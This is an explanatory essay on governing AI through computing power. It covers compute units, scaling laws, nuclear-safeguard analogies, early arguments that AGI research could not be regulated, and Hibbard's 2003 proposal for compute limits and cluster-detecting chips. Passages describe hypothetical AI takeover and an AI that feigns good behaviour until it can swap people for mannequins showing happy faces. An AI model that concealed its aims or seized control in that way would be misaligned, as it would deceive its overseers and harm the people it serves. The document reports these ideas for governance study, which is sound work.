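# How AI's dependence on computing power changed what regulators could control

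## What compute is and how it relates to AI capability

Compute is the computing power that developers use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI). The word covers both the work that computers have done, measured in arithmetic operations, and the capacity to do it, measured in chips. Compute governance means regulating AI by controlling compute or by using information about it. For example, a government might restrict sales of the most powerful chips, or require a company to report any AI model that takes more than a set number of operations to produce. Such rules assume that the amount of compute behind an AI system is a fair guide to what the system can do. There is good evidence that compute predicts a model's average error, but considerably weaker evidence that it predicts any one ability.

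### Algorithms, data and compute

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. A computer sets these values during training. It runs a batch of examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this with the next batch. For a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, the examples are text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the right answer at each point is the next token.

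*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) identifies three technical inputs to such a model: data, algorithms and compute. Data is what the model trains on. Algorithms are the procedures, including the layout of the network and the method for adjusting it. Compute carries out those procedures on the data. Skilled people have to combine the three, and one input can partly substitute for another. In 2017, the inventors of the transformer, the network design that most language models use, had about as much data and compute as earlier researchers, but their design got more out of both. Algorithmic efficiency refers to how little compute it takes to reach a given capability.

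Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce a model, and inference compute is the number used each time the finished model runs, for instance to answer a question. The training total includes both a long main run, in which the model processes most of its data, and later rounds that make the model more useful, such as training on human ratings of its answers. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues wrote that these later rounds typically needed much less compute than the main run.

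### Operations and operations per second

The usual unit of compute is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation, which is one addition, multiplication or similar step on decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs each second, so the two units differ in the same way as litres and litres per minute. Many writers use "FLOPs" for one and "FLOPS" for the other. These abbreviations are easy to confuse, and the online post *Avoid the abbreviation “FLOPs”* argues against the habit. The difference matters in regulation because a limit in FLOP/s applies to a machine or cluster, while a limit in FLOP applies to a piece of work, however long it takes and whatever hardware does it.

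Nvidia's H100 is an AI chip, a processor for the parallel arithmetic that neural networks need. The technical note *peak FLOPS* calculates the chip's top rate from its 528 arithmetic units, each of which can perform 1,024 operations per clock tick. At 1.83 billion ticks a second, that gives about 989 trillion FLOP/s. At that rate, one H100 would perform about 8.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day. Some researchers use a unit of nearly the same size, the petaFLOP/s-day, which is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s sustained for 24 hours, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

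The top rate applies to numbers stored in 16 bits. For more precise 32-bit numbers, processed on the chip's general-purpose circuits, *peak FLOPS* gives 66.9 trillion FLOP/s, about a fifteenth as much. A rule based on operations therefore has to specify which operations count. Sastry and colleagues prefer the term "operations", which covers any number format, because developers increasingly train with less precise numbers.

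### Estimating training compute

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derive an approximation for training compute that the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses. Let N be the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in training. To process one token, the computer multiplies by each parameter about once and adds the result to a running sum, which makes roughly 2N operations. It then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, at about twice the cost, or another 4N. That makes 6N operations per token, and over the whole run:

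C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute in FLOP.

For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20.2 billion tokens of text, C = 6 × (1 × 10⁹) × (20.2 × 10⁹), or about 1.21 × 10²⁰ FLOP. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) lists the same figure for a model of this size. One H100 at its top rate would need about 34 hours to train the model, and longer in practice, since no chip runs at its top rate throughout.

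Inference has no backward step, so the same model needs only about 2N, or 2 billion, FLOP for each token. Inference would therefore have used as much compute as training once the model had processed about 60 billion tokens for users, three times the number it was trained on. A model with millions of users can pass that point. Sastry and colleagues cite a Google estimate that inference used 60 percent of the company's machine-learning energy in 2019, 2020 and 2021, before chatbots were widely used.

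The approximation is rough. For Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model that DeepMind trained on 300 billion tokens, 6ND comes to 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues give 5.76 × 10²³. That difference hardly matters when comparing models whose compute differs a thousandfold, but it could matter a good deal to a company just under a legal limit. Still, a developer chooses N and D in advance, so both the company and a regulator can estimate C before a training run begins.

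### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, for how a model's error changes with its size, data or training compute. Kaplan and colleagues trained transformer language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, and also varied the proportions of the networks and the amount of text per training step. They measured loss on text not used in training; loss is high when a model gives a low probability to the token that comes next. With enough data and a model of the right size for the budget, loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of about −0.05, across eight orders of magnitude. This relation is a straight line on a graph where each step along either axis multiplies the value by ten. The proportions of the network mattered little by comparison.

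With an exponent of −0.05, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute, if the trend continued that far. It cannot continue indefinitely, because human text is partly unpredictable and the loss therefore has a minimum above zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local descriptions whose slopes differ between experimental settings. Within the range where a law held, though, developers could use small runs to estimate the loss of a much larger one, which made the larger run easier to justify.

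Kaplan's advice on how to divide a compute budget between parameters and data did not last. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and concluded that both should grow at the same rate, by a factor of about 3.2 each for a tenfold budget. They put the disagreement down partly to the learning rate, the size of the adjustments to the parameters. The earlier team had used one schedule for it whatever the length of the run, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be. One of the three methods in the 2022 paper fits the loss L to the formula

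L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where E is the floor, the second term is the penalty for too small a model and the third is the penalty for too little training data. A, B, α and β are constants that come out of the fit.

Hoffmann's team tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, a model with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, on more than four times as many tokens with about the same compute. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0 percent. Hoffmann and colleagues concede that this was a single pair of large runs. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reports that other teams also found roughly equal growth in parameters and tokens, though one of them found that better data calls for fewer tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) attributes the near-constant ratio, about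 20 tokens per parameter, to α and β being almost equal.

Many developers now deliberately depart from that ratio. As *Agentic Large Language Models* describes, they train a small model on far more text than the formula recommends because a small model costs less to run. Two models trained with the same amount of compute may therefore differ in ability because one team used a better training recipe or chose a smaller model to reduce running costs.

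Scaling laws predict a model's loss, or prediction error, but particular abilities do not improve at a fixed rate as loss falls. Performance on an individual task can stay flat and then improve suddenly, as Sastry and colleagues note. Part of the suddenness may come from the scoring. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets credit only for a correct final answer. If its chance of getting each step right rises from 80 to 90 to 99 percent, its chance of a correct answer rises from 11 to 35 to 90 percent. Some researchers have concluded that the jumps result largely from all-or-nothing tests. Others reply that real-world tasks often require complete success, and that it has been hard to identify in advance a smoother measure that predicts it.

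Chinchilla's gains over Gopher were also uneven. It did better in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, tied in two and did worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. Inference compute also affects capability, because a developer can match a larger model by running many copies of a smaller one and picking the best answer. Sastry and colleagues consider training compute only a high-level proxy for capability, and they expect direct tests of what models can do to allow better-targeted rules.

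### Insight and scale

Researchers have long disagreed about whether AI progress is limited by ideas or by computing power. On the insight-driven view, artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work at or above human level, requires a conceptual discovery that a small team could make and run on modest hardware. McCarthy (2007), a founder of the field, held in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* that the computers of thirty years earlier were already fast enough, had anyone known how to program them. The scaling paradigm instead seeks to improve AI mainly by training larger models on more data with more compute. Its best-known short statement, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), argues from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition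 and computer vision, where researchers first built in human knowledge but were later outperformed by simpler search or learning methods that could use more computation. The essay relies on selected successes, and it leaves room for ideas, since somebody had to invent the search and learning methods. Sutton also assumed that computation would keep getting cheaper. If it does, work that needs a giant cluster one year may need a much smaller one some years later, which would make AI harder to regulate through its hardware.

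### Governance handles

A governance handle is an input or a step in making a technology that an authority can observe and restrict. Enriched uranium is a standard example from outside AI. Uranium-235 is the isotope that sustains an explosive chain reaction. It makes up about 0.711 percent of natural uranium, according to a glossary from Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade. A bomb needs a far higher share, and raising it, a process called enrichment, is slow and expensive and takes specialised plants. Knowledge of weapon design spreads more easily, but Sastry and colleagues point to historical cases in which it was not enough to produce a weapon.

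Authorities therefore keep count of the material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses inspections and records, known as safeguards, to verify that states keep their undertakings about nuclear material. It distinguishes uranium containing at least 20 percent uranium-235 from uranium containing less. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) gives the corresponding amounts as 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235, roughly enough for one bomb, for the first category and 75 kilograms for the second. Full safeguards begin once the material is pure enough for fuel fabrication or enrichment, so they do not cover mining or ore processing. Groups of exporting countries also keep "trigger lists" of nuclear material and equipment whose export requires safeguards in the receiving state. The IAEA does not promise absolute assurance and relies on the risk of early detection to deter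 states from diverting material to weapons.

Sastry and colleagues compare an AI chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to a uranium enrichment plant. Chips are physical objects that an authority can count and an owner can keep others from using, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. A large cluster of them draws so much power that it is hard to hide. Data and algorithms, by contrast, cost almost nothing to copy once they are public. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Chips give off no radiation, so they are harder to detect at a border than uranium. Training also produces a file, the model's parameters. Unlike someone with the plans for a bomb, who still needs uranium, someone who obtains this file can skip the training and needs only the much smaller amount of compute that it takes to run the model.

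## Why early theorists thought AGI research could not be regulated

The comparison between AI chips and uranium centrifuges is fairly recent. From about 2000 to 2015, people who wrote about the dangers of AGI usually contrasted it with nuclear weapons. A bomb programme needs enrichment plants or reactors, they argued, whereas an AGI project needs only clever people and ordinary computers, so inspectors would have nothing to inspect. Some of these writers wanted the research to stop, and others wanted it to continue with more attention to safety. A minority drew up plans for review boards and treaties, but many doubted that governments could control the work at all.

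No single text contains the whole argument. Assembled from several, it has four premises:

1. AGI needs little special hardware.
2. Work on AGI therefore shows few outward signs, and authorities cannot detect it.
3. Computers have too many ordinary uses for governments to restrict them.
4. A single defector, whether a state, a company or a small group, defeats a ban.

The claim that AGI would not need unusual hardware matters most, because the other claims depend on it. If AGI did need unusual machines, an authority could look for those machines and restrict them without restricting other computers, and only the few groups able to afford them could break the rules.

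### Relinquishment and its critics

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, started much of the public debate with "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an article in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. He feared that people would lose control of intelligent machines. He called for "relinquishment", meaning that researchers should give up some lines of work on AI, nanotechnology and genetics, though he did not think this would be easy. He thought these technologies were especially dangerous because they required only knowledge, not large facilities or rare raw materials.

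Joy suggested that scientists and engineers take something like a Hippocratic oath. In the law review essay *Accelerating AI* (2010), McGinnis argued that the oath would fail for several reasons. Many scientists would refuse it because they did not share Joy's forecast. Governments would not let their scientists honour it, since advances in computing mattered to national defence, and private industry would pay well for the forbidden work. Even willing scientists would struggle to predict which discoveries would lead to AGI. A rule about computing hardware would avoid this last problem, which affects any rule that sorts research by topic.

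The inventor Ray Kurzweil was more optimistic than Joy about the technology. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals, reports that he criticised broad relinquishment but accepted a "fine-grained" version, which would ban some dangerous aspects of a technology while allowing general work on it to continue. He thought even this might be insufficient for AGI, and hoped that fostering good values in society would lead people to build machines that reflected them. Fine-grained relinquishment also requires someone to identify the dangerous part, and James Hughes, whose work the survey covers, argued that AGI research has no clear line between safe and dangerous work.

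Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, at first objected to regulation on different grounds. His *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), a treatise on how to build an AI that benefits people, marks its policy headings on regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign and the one on "selective support" with a plus sign. He expected that if anyone tried to get Congress to enforce a set of regulations, the final version would be "completely unworkable". Hibbard (2003) quoted and attacked this remark in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky also thought regulation was unnecessary, because the most advanced projects would tend to have the most capable researchers.

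His prediction about Congress concerns legislators' competence. It would apply equally to AI that runs on a laptop and AI that needs a warehouse of processors, so later changes in compute don't refute it. He made the argument from hardware in his later work.

### How much hardware AGI would need

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) called it very doubtful that large computers were what made AI possible. He thought futurists talked about hardware because its progress was easy to measure, whereas nobody could plot how well people understood intelligence.

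Yudkowsky still thought hardware mattered. He proposed that the better the computers, the less a builder needs to understand about intelligence. Natural selection is the extreme case, since it produced human minds with no understanding, through enormous trial and error. On this account, AGI has no fixed minimum hardware requirement. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 months to two years, would steadily lower the understanding required. Yudkowsky regretted this because he saw no reason why faster computers should make an AI safer. The trade-off gives regulators some reason to care about hardware, since the builders who understand least need the most of it.

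Yudkowsky compared the human brain with the chimpanzee's. The human brain is about three times as large and its prefrontal area about six times as large, a modest difference compared with the gap in ability. He inferred that software matters more than hardware, but also that a fairly small hardware upgrade could support a large improvement in software. He imagined the makers of a promising prototype receiving another $100 million and spending it on a thousand times as much computing power. He doubted that the result would be a thousand times as intelligent, but admitted that his doubt carried little weight without a way to calculate the answer.

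Other evidence came from estimates of the brain's speed. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom compared such estimates with hardware trends and made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. Sotala and Yampolskiy give his estimate for the brain as about 10¹⁷ operations per second, and the roboticist Hans Moravec's as 10¹⁴. In November 2012 the fastest supercomputer reached about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and the five-hundredth fastest about 10¹³. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that the brain's operations and FLOPs are not directly comparable, but taken at face value, the figures mean that the fastest supercomputer was already a hundred times as fast as a brain by Moravec's estimate and a tenth as fast by Bostrom's.

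No program of the time had anything like a person's general ability to learn. If the hardware was nearly good enough, then the software was presumably what was missing, as McCarthy believed of the computers of the 1970s. Some writers went on to predict a "hardware overhang", in which cheap computers would be plentiful enough to run thousands or millions of copies of the right program by the time someone found it.

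This reasoning leaves out the computation needed to produce the program. The estimates describe only how fast a machine must be to run something like a brain. Over 30 years of learning, or roughly 10⁹ seconds, a brain would perform 10²³ operations on Moravec's estimate and 10²⁶ on Bostrom's. If each operation counts as one FLOP, the five-hundredth fastest supercomputer of 2012 would have needed about 300 years to perform the smaller number. A small team could avoid needing that much computation only if it could write an intelligent program more or less directly, or find a way for the program to learn with much less.

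Many early theorists thought that someone would design an AGI that could run on existing machines. Sotala and Yampolskiy contrast AGI with brain emulation, a proposed technique for copying a human brain in detail, which would take a great deal of computing power. The designers of an AGI might instead choose principles that needed little enough computing power for existing machines. Their survey repeats Yudkowsky's analogy that it is easier to work out the principles of flight and build a Boeing 747 than to enlarge a living bird until it can carry passengers. They also offer an opposing analogy, that someone who knows no architecture may find it easier to copy a sturdy house than to design one.

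Early believers in neural networks hoped that training would make a layered network intelligent. Yudkowsky compared this hope to alchemy because they could not say how training would produce intelligence. He did allow that people might reach AI by accumulating working algorithms without understanding the whole, which he considered a route to catastrophe. In 2006 he had little reason to expect this route to be unusually expensive. Kaplan and colleagues did not publish their scaling laws until 2020, and writers in 2006 could see that computers had become vastly faster and cheaper while general intelligence had not arrived.

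### Whether authorities could detect the work

"Artificial intelligence research can be done in a garage," McGinnis wrote, contrasting it with building nuclear weapons. A bomb involves relatively few technologies, while strong AI might be reached by many routes, some not yet discovered. A bomb also requires substantial infrastructure and more money than most non-state groups have, whereas institutions no richer than colleges were already doing AI research. He concluded that verifying a global treaty was hopeless and that a government would struggle to enforce a ban even on its own residents, "at least at current levels of technology".

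This was a fair description of research in 2010, when a graduate student could test new ideas on a desktop computer. But the premise must also hold for the finished system, which may need a very different amount of equipment from the research behind it. McGinnis's own examples of progress only partly support the premise. The self-driving car that won a race run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, fits his description because a university team from Carnegie Mellon built it, but the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 came from IBM, a large corporation.

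In their discussion of international surveillance, Sotala and Yampolskiy repeat the argument that nuclear weapons need a substantial infrastructure, "while AGI needs much less". They cite McGinnis and *Singularity Rising* (2012), a book by the economist James Miller, and offer no separate evidence. Earlier in the same discussion, however, they observe that advanced technological research tends to require major investments, which even fairly modest surveillance might detect. They don't resolve this tension, writing that how much surveillance a ban would require depends on how easy it is to develop AGI in secret, which nobody knew.

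Rented computing also made it less useful to search for suspicious buildings. The survey notes that Amazon, Google and others already rented out vast amounts of computing power by the hour. A small group could therefore assemble a large machine for a short time without owning any of it. But rental companies keep customer and billing records, which an authority can demand to see.

Carl Shulman, in "Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions" (2009), thought that AI might make detection easier. As Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise his work, governments could use limited AI systems to analyse the results of mass surveillance and wiretapping, and so check that nobody was building something more advanced. Machines could also serve as treaty inspectors that might have unlimited access to a country's secrets but report only violations, which would remove one of the usual reasons for refusing inspections.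 The proposal works only if both sides have AI they trust before anyone builds the AI that the treaty forbids. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought a far-reaching surveillance network was unlikely to win political support at the time if AGI risk was its only justification.

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, explained in "Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems" (2016) why AI development is hard to regulate. It can be discreet, since it needs little visible infrastructure, and diffuse, since the people who work on one system may be far apart. It can also be opaque, because outsiders may be unable to discover how a finished system works. Scherer still thought the law could help, and proposed that an agency certify AI systems as safe, with limited liability for the makers of certified systems and strict liability for everyone else. A court can apply such a rule even if nobody found the project beforehand,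 because the injured party brings the case. But the rule would be of little use if the first serious accident were the catastrophe that Joy and Yudkowsky feared.

### Whether governments could restrict computers

Even if AGI needed a lot of computing power, many writers thought computers were too widespread and too useful to control. McGinnis cited an estimate that a mobile phone of his day had a thousand times the computing power of all the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1965, at a millionth of the cost. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip grows a thousandfold in 15 to 20 years. A legal limit on fast computers would therefore either soon restrict ordinary machines or rise so quickly that it restricted nothing. McGinnis also noted that armed forces depended on computing. The United States had used ten Predator drones in 2001 and had 180 by the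 end of 2007, and he did not expect any country to give up that kind of advantage.

Yudkowsky said he would not support a rule restricting the use of supercomputers for AI research. He argued that such machines would soon be ordinary, that the whole AI field would resist, and that only people who ignored a ban would be left using them. Yet he said he would not fight hard against such a rule if it somehow passed, because he did not expect careful researchers to need supercomputers. Since 2023 he has called for international limits on AI training.

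Yudkowsky also conceded in the chapter that regulation might effectively control a small number of very expensive machines, but he thought computing in general was beyond control. Governments could concentrate on plutonium and enriched uranium because those were scarce, while processors were already in watches, phones and dishwashers. He compared the situation to a world in which every car and ship ran on a small amount of enriched uranium, too little to explode, and people lacked the bomb only because the physicist Leo Szilard had not yet thought of the chain reaction.

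The uranium comparison supports his conclusion less than it seems to. Uranium spread across millions of engines is harmless until someone gathers enough of it in one place, which an authority could watch for. Similarly, the processors in dishwashers matter little if AGI takes thousands of fast chips working together. The premise that computers are too common to restrict therefore holds if AGI needs only a few of them, but is much weaker if it needs many.

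The difficulty of defining AGI was another obstacle to regulation. In a 2012 article discussed by Sotala and Yampolskiy, Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt argued that no clear boundary divides AGI from narrow AI and that attempts to draw one had failed. They thought speculative long-term risks were unlikely to lead to regulation of a technology that was vaguely defined, had obvious economic benefits and was useful in many industries. They suggested that regulation might require an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made the prospect of AGI evident to everyone, and that full AGI might then arrive before diplomats could finish a treaty.

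A few people proposed restricting the hardware anyway. Anthony Berglas wanted governments to outlaw the production of more powerful computers, reduce the power of new processors and destroy existing ones. He believed that machines as powerful as a human brain were very close, so freezing progress would not be enough. He later told Sotala and Yampolskiy that he no longer thought an effective restriction was possible. *Slowing Moore's Law* (Branwen, 2012) looked at chip factories instead of computers and found them few, costly and hard to hide. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey covers both proposals under relinquishment, which they reject as a class because they know of no general, multi-use technology that humanity has given up for good. They do not address the point about factories separately.

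### Whether one defector would defeat a ban

In his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. Some need everyone, so a single person or small group can ruin them. Others need a majority, such as most voters or most legislators, and a third kind needs only one capable team. He considered strategies that need everyone unworkable. Majority strategies sometimes succeed, but they can take decades because someone has to build a political movement first. An appeal for nobody to build AGI requires unanimity if a single AGI built anywhere is enough for disaster.

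That condition depends on how quickly an AGI would gain power. Sotala and Yampolskiy use the term "hard takeoff" for a case in which an AGI takes effective control of the world within a few years or less, and "soft takeoff" for a slower rise that leaves people time to respond. After a hard takeoff, the cooperation of every other country would make no difference. During a soft takeoff, other governments might notice the defector's project and stop it, or at least prepare for it. Writers who thought a ban hopeless often also considered a hard takeoff likely, and for them enforcement had to be close to perfect.

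The difficulty of enforcement also depends on how many groups have the hardware to attempt AGI. Suppose that an authority has a 99 percent chance of stopping any one group that tries to build it, and that the attempts are independent. If ten groups try, the authority has about a 90 percent chance of stopping them all. If a thousand try, the chance is below one in 20,000. An enforcement system might therefore be adequate if only a handful of large companies and states could build AGI, even if it would be hopeless against hobbyists.

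States that violate a ban are harder to stop than other violators, even when there are only a few. McGinnis argued that if the United States gave up AI, "rogue nations" would have a greater incentive to develop it. He also argued that a treaty would face the same obstacles as nuclear disarmament, citing Iran and North Korea. On this view, a ban would fail, and it would do harm by leaving AI to the governments least likely to use it carefully. He preferred that the United States fund research into safe AI, with expert panels choosing the projects, as the National Institutes of Health do for medicine.

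Miller thought the race could become violent. According to the survey, his book argues that each nation would be better off under a treaty, but that a secret programme would be so easy to run that most nations might cheat. A country that was losing might even start a nuclear war to keep its rival from finishing first. Companies would compete in a similar way, each taking risks because it assumed another company would take them otherwise. Shulman thought the danger might instead push leaders to cooperate more than usual. Neither had a close precedent to draw on, and both predictions depend partly on whether rivals can see what the others are doing.

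The argument also leaves out what a ban could achieve before it failed. If safety research needs time, a restriction that holds for ten years and then breaks down may still have been worth having. Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss a related idea, "differential intellectual progress", which means advancing safety work faster than capability work. A rule could help with this even if it let some projects through, as long as it slowed the most dangerous ones. Despite the difficulties they had listed, they generally favoured regulating AGI research, since many technologies had come under international rules before and an AGI arms race seemed to them one of the worst possible outcomes. They could not say which kind of regulation would be most effective.

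## Two early proposals to regulate AI through hardware

Early writers who thought AGI research could not be regulated were usually thinking of computers, which are everywhere. The factories that make their chips, called fabs, are much rarer, and at least two people saw early on that governments could use this. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, suggested in 2003 that powerful chips should stop working in large clusters that had not passed an inspection. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, argued in 2012 that states could slow the improvement of processors by regulating the fabs. Neither proposal won much support. Hibbard's chief critic denied that an AI's power was proportional to its hardware, and Branwen expected slower chips to delay the copying of human brains more than the invention of AGI.

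### The dispute before the proposal

Hibbard first made his case in a critique of the Singularity Institute (SIAI), posted on 9 May 2003 to AGI and SL4, two mailing lists whose members discussed the "singularity", a time when machine intelligence would rise very quickly to high levels. He expected individual researchers to have the crucial ideas and wealthy organisations to obtain them by reading, buying or seizing them. The most powerful AIs would then run on "the $5,000,000,000 computers owned by wealthy organizations", while researchers had $5,000 desktops. He predicted that companies would build AIs to seek profit, and governments would build them to seek political and military power, unless a public movement forced through laws to prevent this.

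The next day Yudkowsky (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, listed six assumptions that he thought lay behind these recommendations. He rejected all of them:

1. AIs are powerful tools that serve their users' short-term goals.
2. The power of AIs is "proportional to the computing resources invested in them", and all developers can use much the same theory.
3. No AI improves itself rapidly, so there is no hard takeoff and no decisive "first" AI.
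4. Anyone can reliably give an AI whatever values they choose.
5. Government employees can look at a design and tell whether it is safe.
6. The important choices are ones that officials can understand and that voters have reason to dispute.

The second and third assumptions involve hardware. If an AI's power is not proportional to its compute, an authority that watches large computers may miss a dangerous project on a small one. And if an AI can rapidly improve its own program, the authority cannot reliably predict what it will become from the machine it starts on.

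Yudkowsky agreed that the largest computers were the most dangerous, but for a different reason. He thought that people who did not understand intelligence "may be able to brute-force AI given truly insane amounts of computing power", but that nobody could make an AI safe that way. This was an early form of the trade-off between hardware and understanding in his 2006 chapter. It is a reason to limit large computers even for someone who rejects the second assumption, though Yudkowsky did not draw that conclusion. He knew of no guidelines that would make a project safe unless the researcher already understood enough to have written them, and he saw no chance of forcing a safe design on a developer who opposed it. Both objections concern rules about how to build an AI and have little bearing on a rule about who may assemble a large computer.

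On 11 May Hibbard denied holding several of the six assumptions but defended a version of the second. He wrote that an AI's power depended on its computing resources and the efficiency of its algorithms, and that nobody had managed to keep important algorithms secret for long. If every powerful organisation can get the algorithms, differences in computing power matter more. The scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues support a weaker claim than proportionality, since ten times the compute lowered a language model's loss by only about 11 percent.

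Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher on the list, suggested on 23 May that the main disagreement was about whether to expect a hard or a soft takeoff. In a message on 26 May, Hibbard predicted a soft one. He thought real intelligence was decades away because nobody was making progress on the "grounding problem", which is how to connect words and reasoning to sensory experience. He believed solving it would take much faster computers than AI researchers were using. He wanted no regulation until some project achieved a breakthrough, because he thought earlier rules would only get in the way of experiments.

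Hibbard conceded that governments could not prevent every outlaw project. But he argued that having to hide large computers, designers and network connections would slow an outlaw down, while a public project could draw on a federal budget of $2.3 trillion. He later added that enforcement had to last only until the singularity, when safe AIs would take over the problem. His plan could therefore tolerate some outlaw projects, as long as safe AI was built first.

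Yudkowsky responded by challenging advocates of regulation to name "one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable", that would improve the chances of a safe singularity if the government tried to enforce it. He said every advocate so far had failed to do so.

### Hibbard's rule for learning machines

Hibbard answered on 29 May with a draft rule, warning that he had no practical experience of regulation or law enforcement. Under the rule, any machine that could learn and perform at least N mathematical operations per second would have to start with human happiness as its only goal. He counted a machine as learning if its responses to inputs changed over time. Experts in human behaviour would train a program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and the learning machine would treat that program's output as its reward.

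N had to be high enough to exempt unintelligent applications such as weather prediction, and low enough to cover anything much more intelligent than a person. Hibbard guessed 10¹⁵, based on the opinions of various experts. Owners of harmless learning machines above the limit could apply for exemptions and submit to inspection. To show where he expected machine intelligence to appear, Hibbard linked to a photograph of the Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer that was then the fastest in the world. It ran at 4 × 10¹³ operations per second, a twenty-fifth of his limit, so the rule would not have applied to any existing machine.

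In the stricter of the two forms of enforcement he described, only a government project like the Manhattan Project could develop learning machines above the limit. The looser form would also allow licensed projects outside the government, with inspectors working inside the design teams. The designers would have to convince the inspectors that their machines complied.

The authorities would find illegal projects by looking for expert designers and large amounts of computing power. Police could recruit informers, because an ambitious project involves many people, some of whom take bribes or fall out with the others. On computing power, Hibbard observed that chips were widely available, "but chip factories aren't". People were already discussing a scheme, known as TCPA, that would use this concentration to build copyright protection into every chip. Hibbard opposed TCPA but thought a similar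 device could help to police AI. Later proposals for on-chip monitoring resemble this idea.

For the chip controls, Hibbard used a second number, M, which he put at 1,000 or 10,000. Any chip faster than N/M (10¹² or 10¹¹ operations per second) would detect when it was part of a large cluster working on a tightly coupled problem, one whose parts constantly exchange results. It would then stop working unless it had an inspection certificate. Governments could also ban open sales of these chips and allow them only in inspected server centres. Anyone could still buy slower chips, but an outlaw would have to gather and power more than M of them to reach N. Hibbard thought home users would lose little, since they needed fast chips mainly for graphics and sound, and 10¹² operations per second was plenty for those.

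Treaties would prohibit military use of learning machines above the limit, and an international body like the IAEA would coordinate inspections.

Hibbard also listed "wild cards" that could upset the plan. Saddam Hussein might buy a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hire brilliant designers. At 10⁹ operations per second each, the consoles would together reach N, but each would be far too slow to need the cut-off device. Some new technology might let anyone with $100 million build machines capable of 10³⁰ operations per second. An AI project such as Novamente, which Goertzel led, might also reach human-level intelligence with just 10¹¹ operations per second, a ten-thousandth of the limit.

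### Yudkowsky's reply to the rule

Yudkowsky replied about an hour and a half later, attacking the goal that the rule would give every powerful machine. He argued that an AI that sought the outward signs of happiness could drug people, or replace them with vast numbers of tiny mannequins wearing the right expressions. It would appear to behave well until it had the power to do this. Hibbard answered on 30 May that an intelligent machine would learn how human happiness depended on family life, freedom, meaningful work and friends. He wrote that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. This does not fully answer the objection, because a machine could understand what people mean by happiness and still pursue the signals its designers had rewarded.

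The other dispute was about democracy. "Congress is not capable of understanding how little it knows", Yudkowsky wrote, and he cited Hibbard's proposal as an example of the fatal errors democracy would make. Samantha Atkins, another member of the list, had argued on 21 May that most Americans knew too little to be trusted with such a question. Hibbard saw this as contempt for ordinary people, and compared it with his debates with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s.

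Yudkowsky does not mention the chip controls in the passages of his reply that Hibbard quoted or kept on his website. A government could have adopted the controls without the happiness rule, but Hibbard had proposed them to enforce that rule. If the rule would produce lethal machines, as Yudkowsky believed, better enforcement would make things worse.

They still disagreed three years later. In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2006), Hibbard asked whether the Singularity Institute intended to build AI first and take over the world before governments had time to react. If not, he asked, who other than a government could enforce its design? In *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (2006), written the same day, he complained that an upcoming conference had no speaker in favour of regulation.

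### Hibbard's limit and one modern chip

Nvidia's H100 performs about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per second, by the calculation in *peak FLOPS*. That is almost exactly N, Hibbard's limit for an entire machine, and about 1,000 times his limit for an unrestricted chip, or 10,000 times if M is 10,000. Hibbard did not specify which operations count. In 32-bit arithmetic, which is much slower on the H100, reaching N would take 15 chips. No supercomputer could reach N in 2003, but now about one chip or a couple of servers would be enough, depending on the arithmetic.

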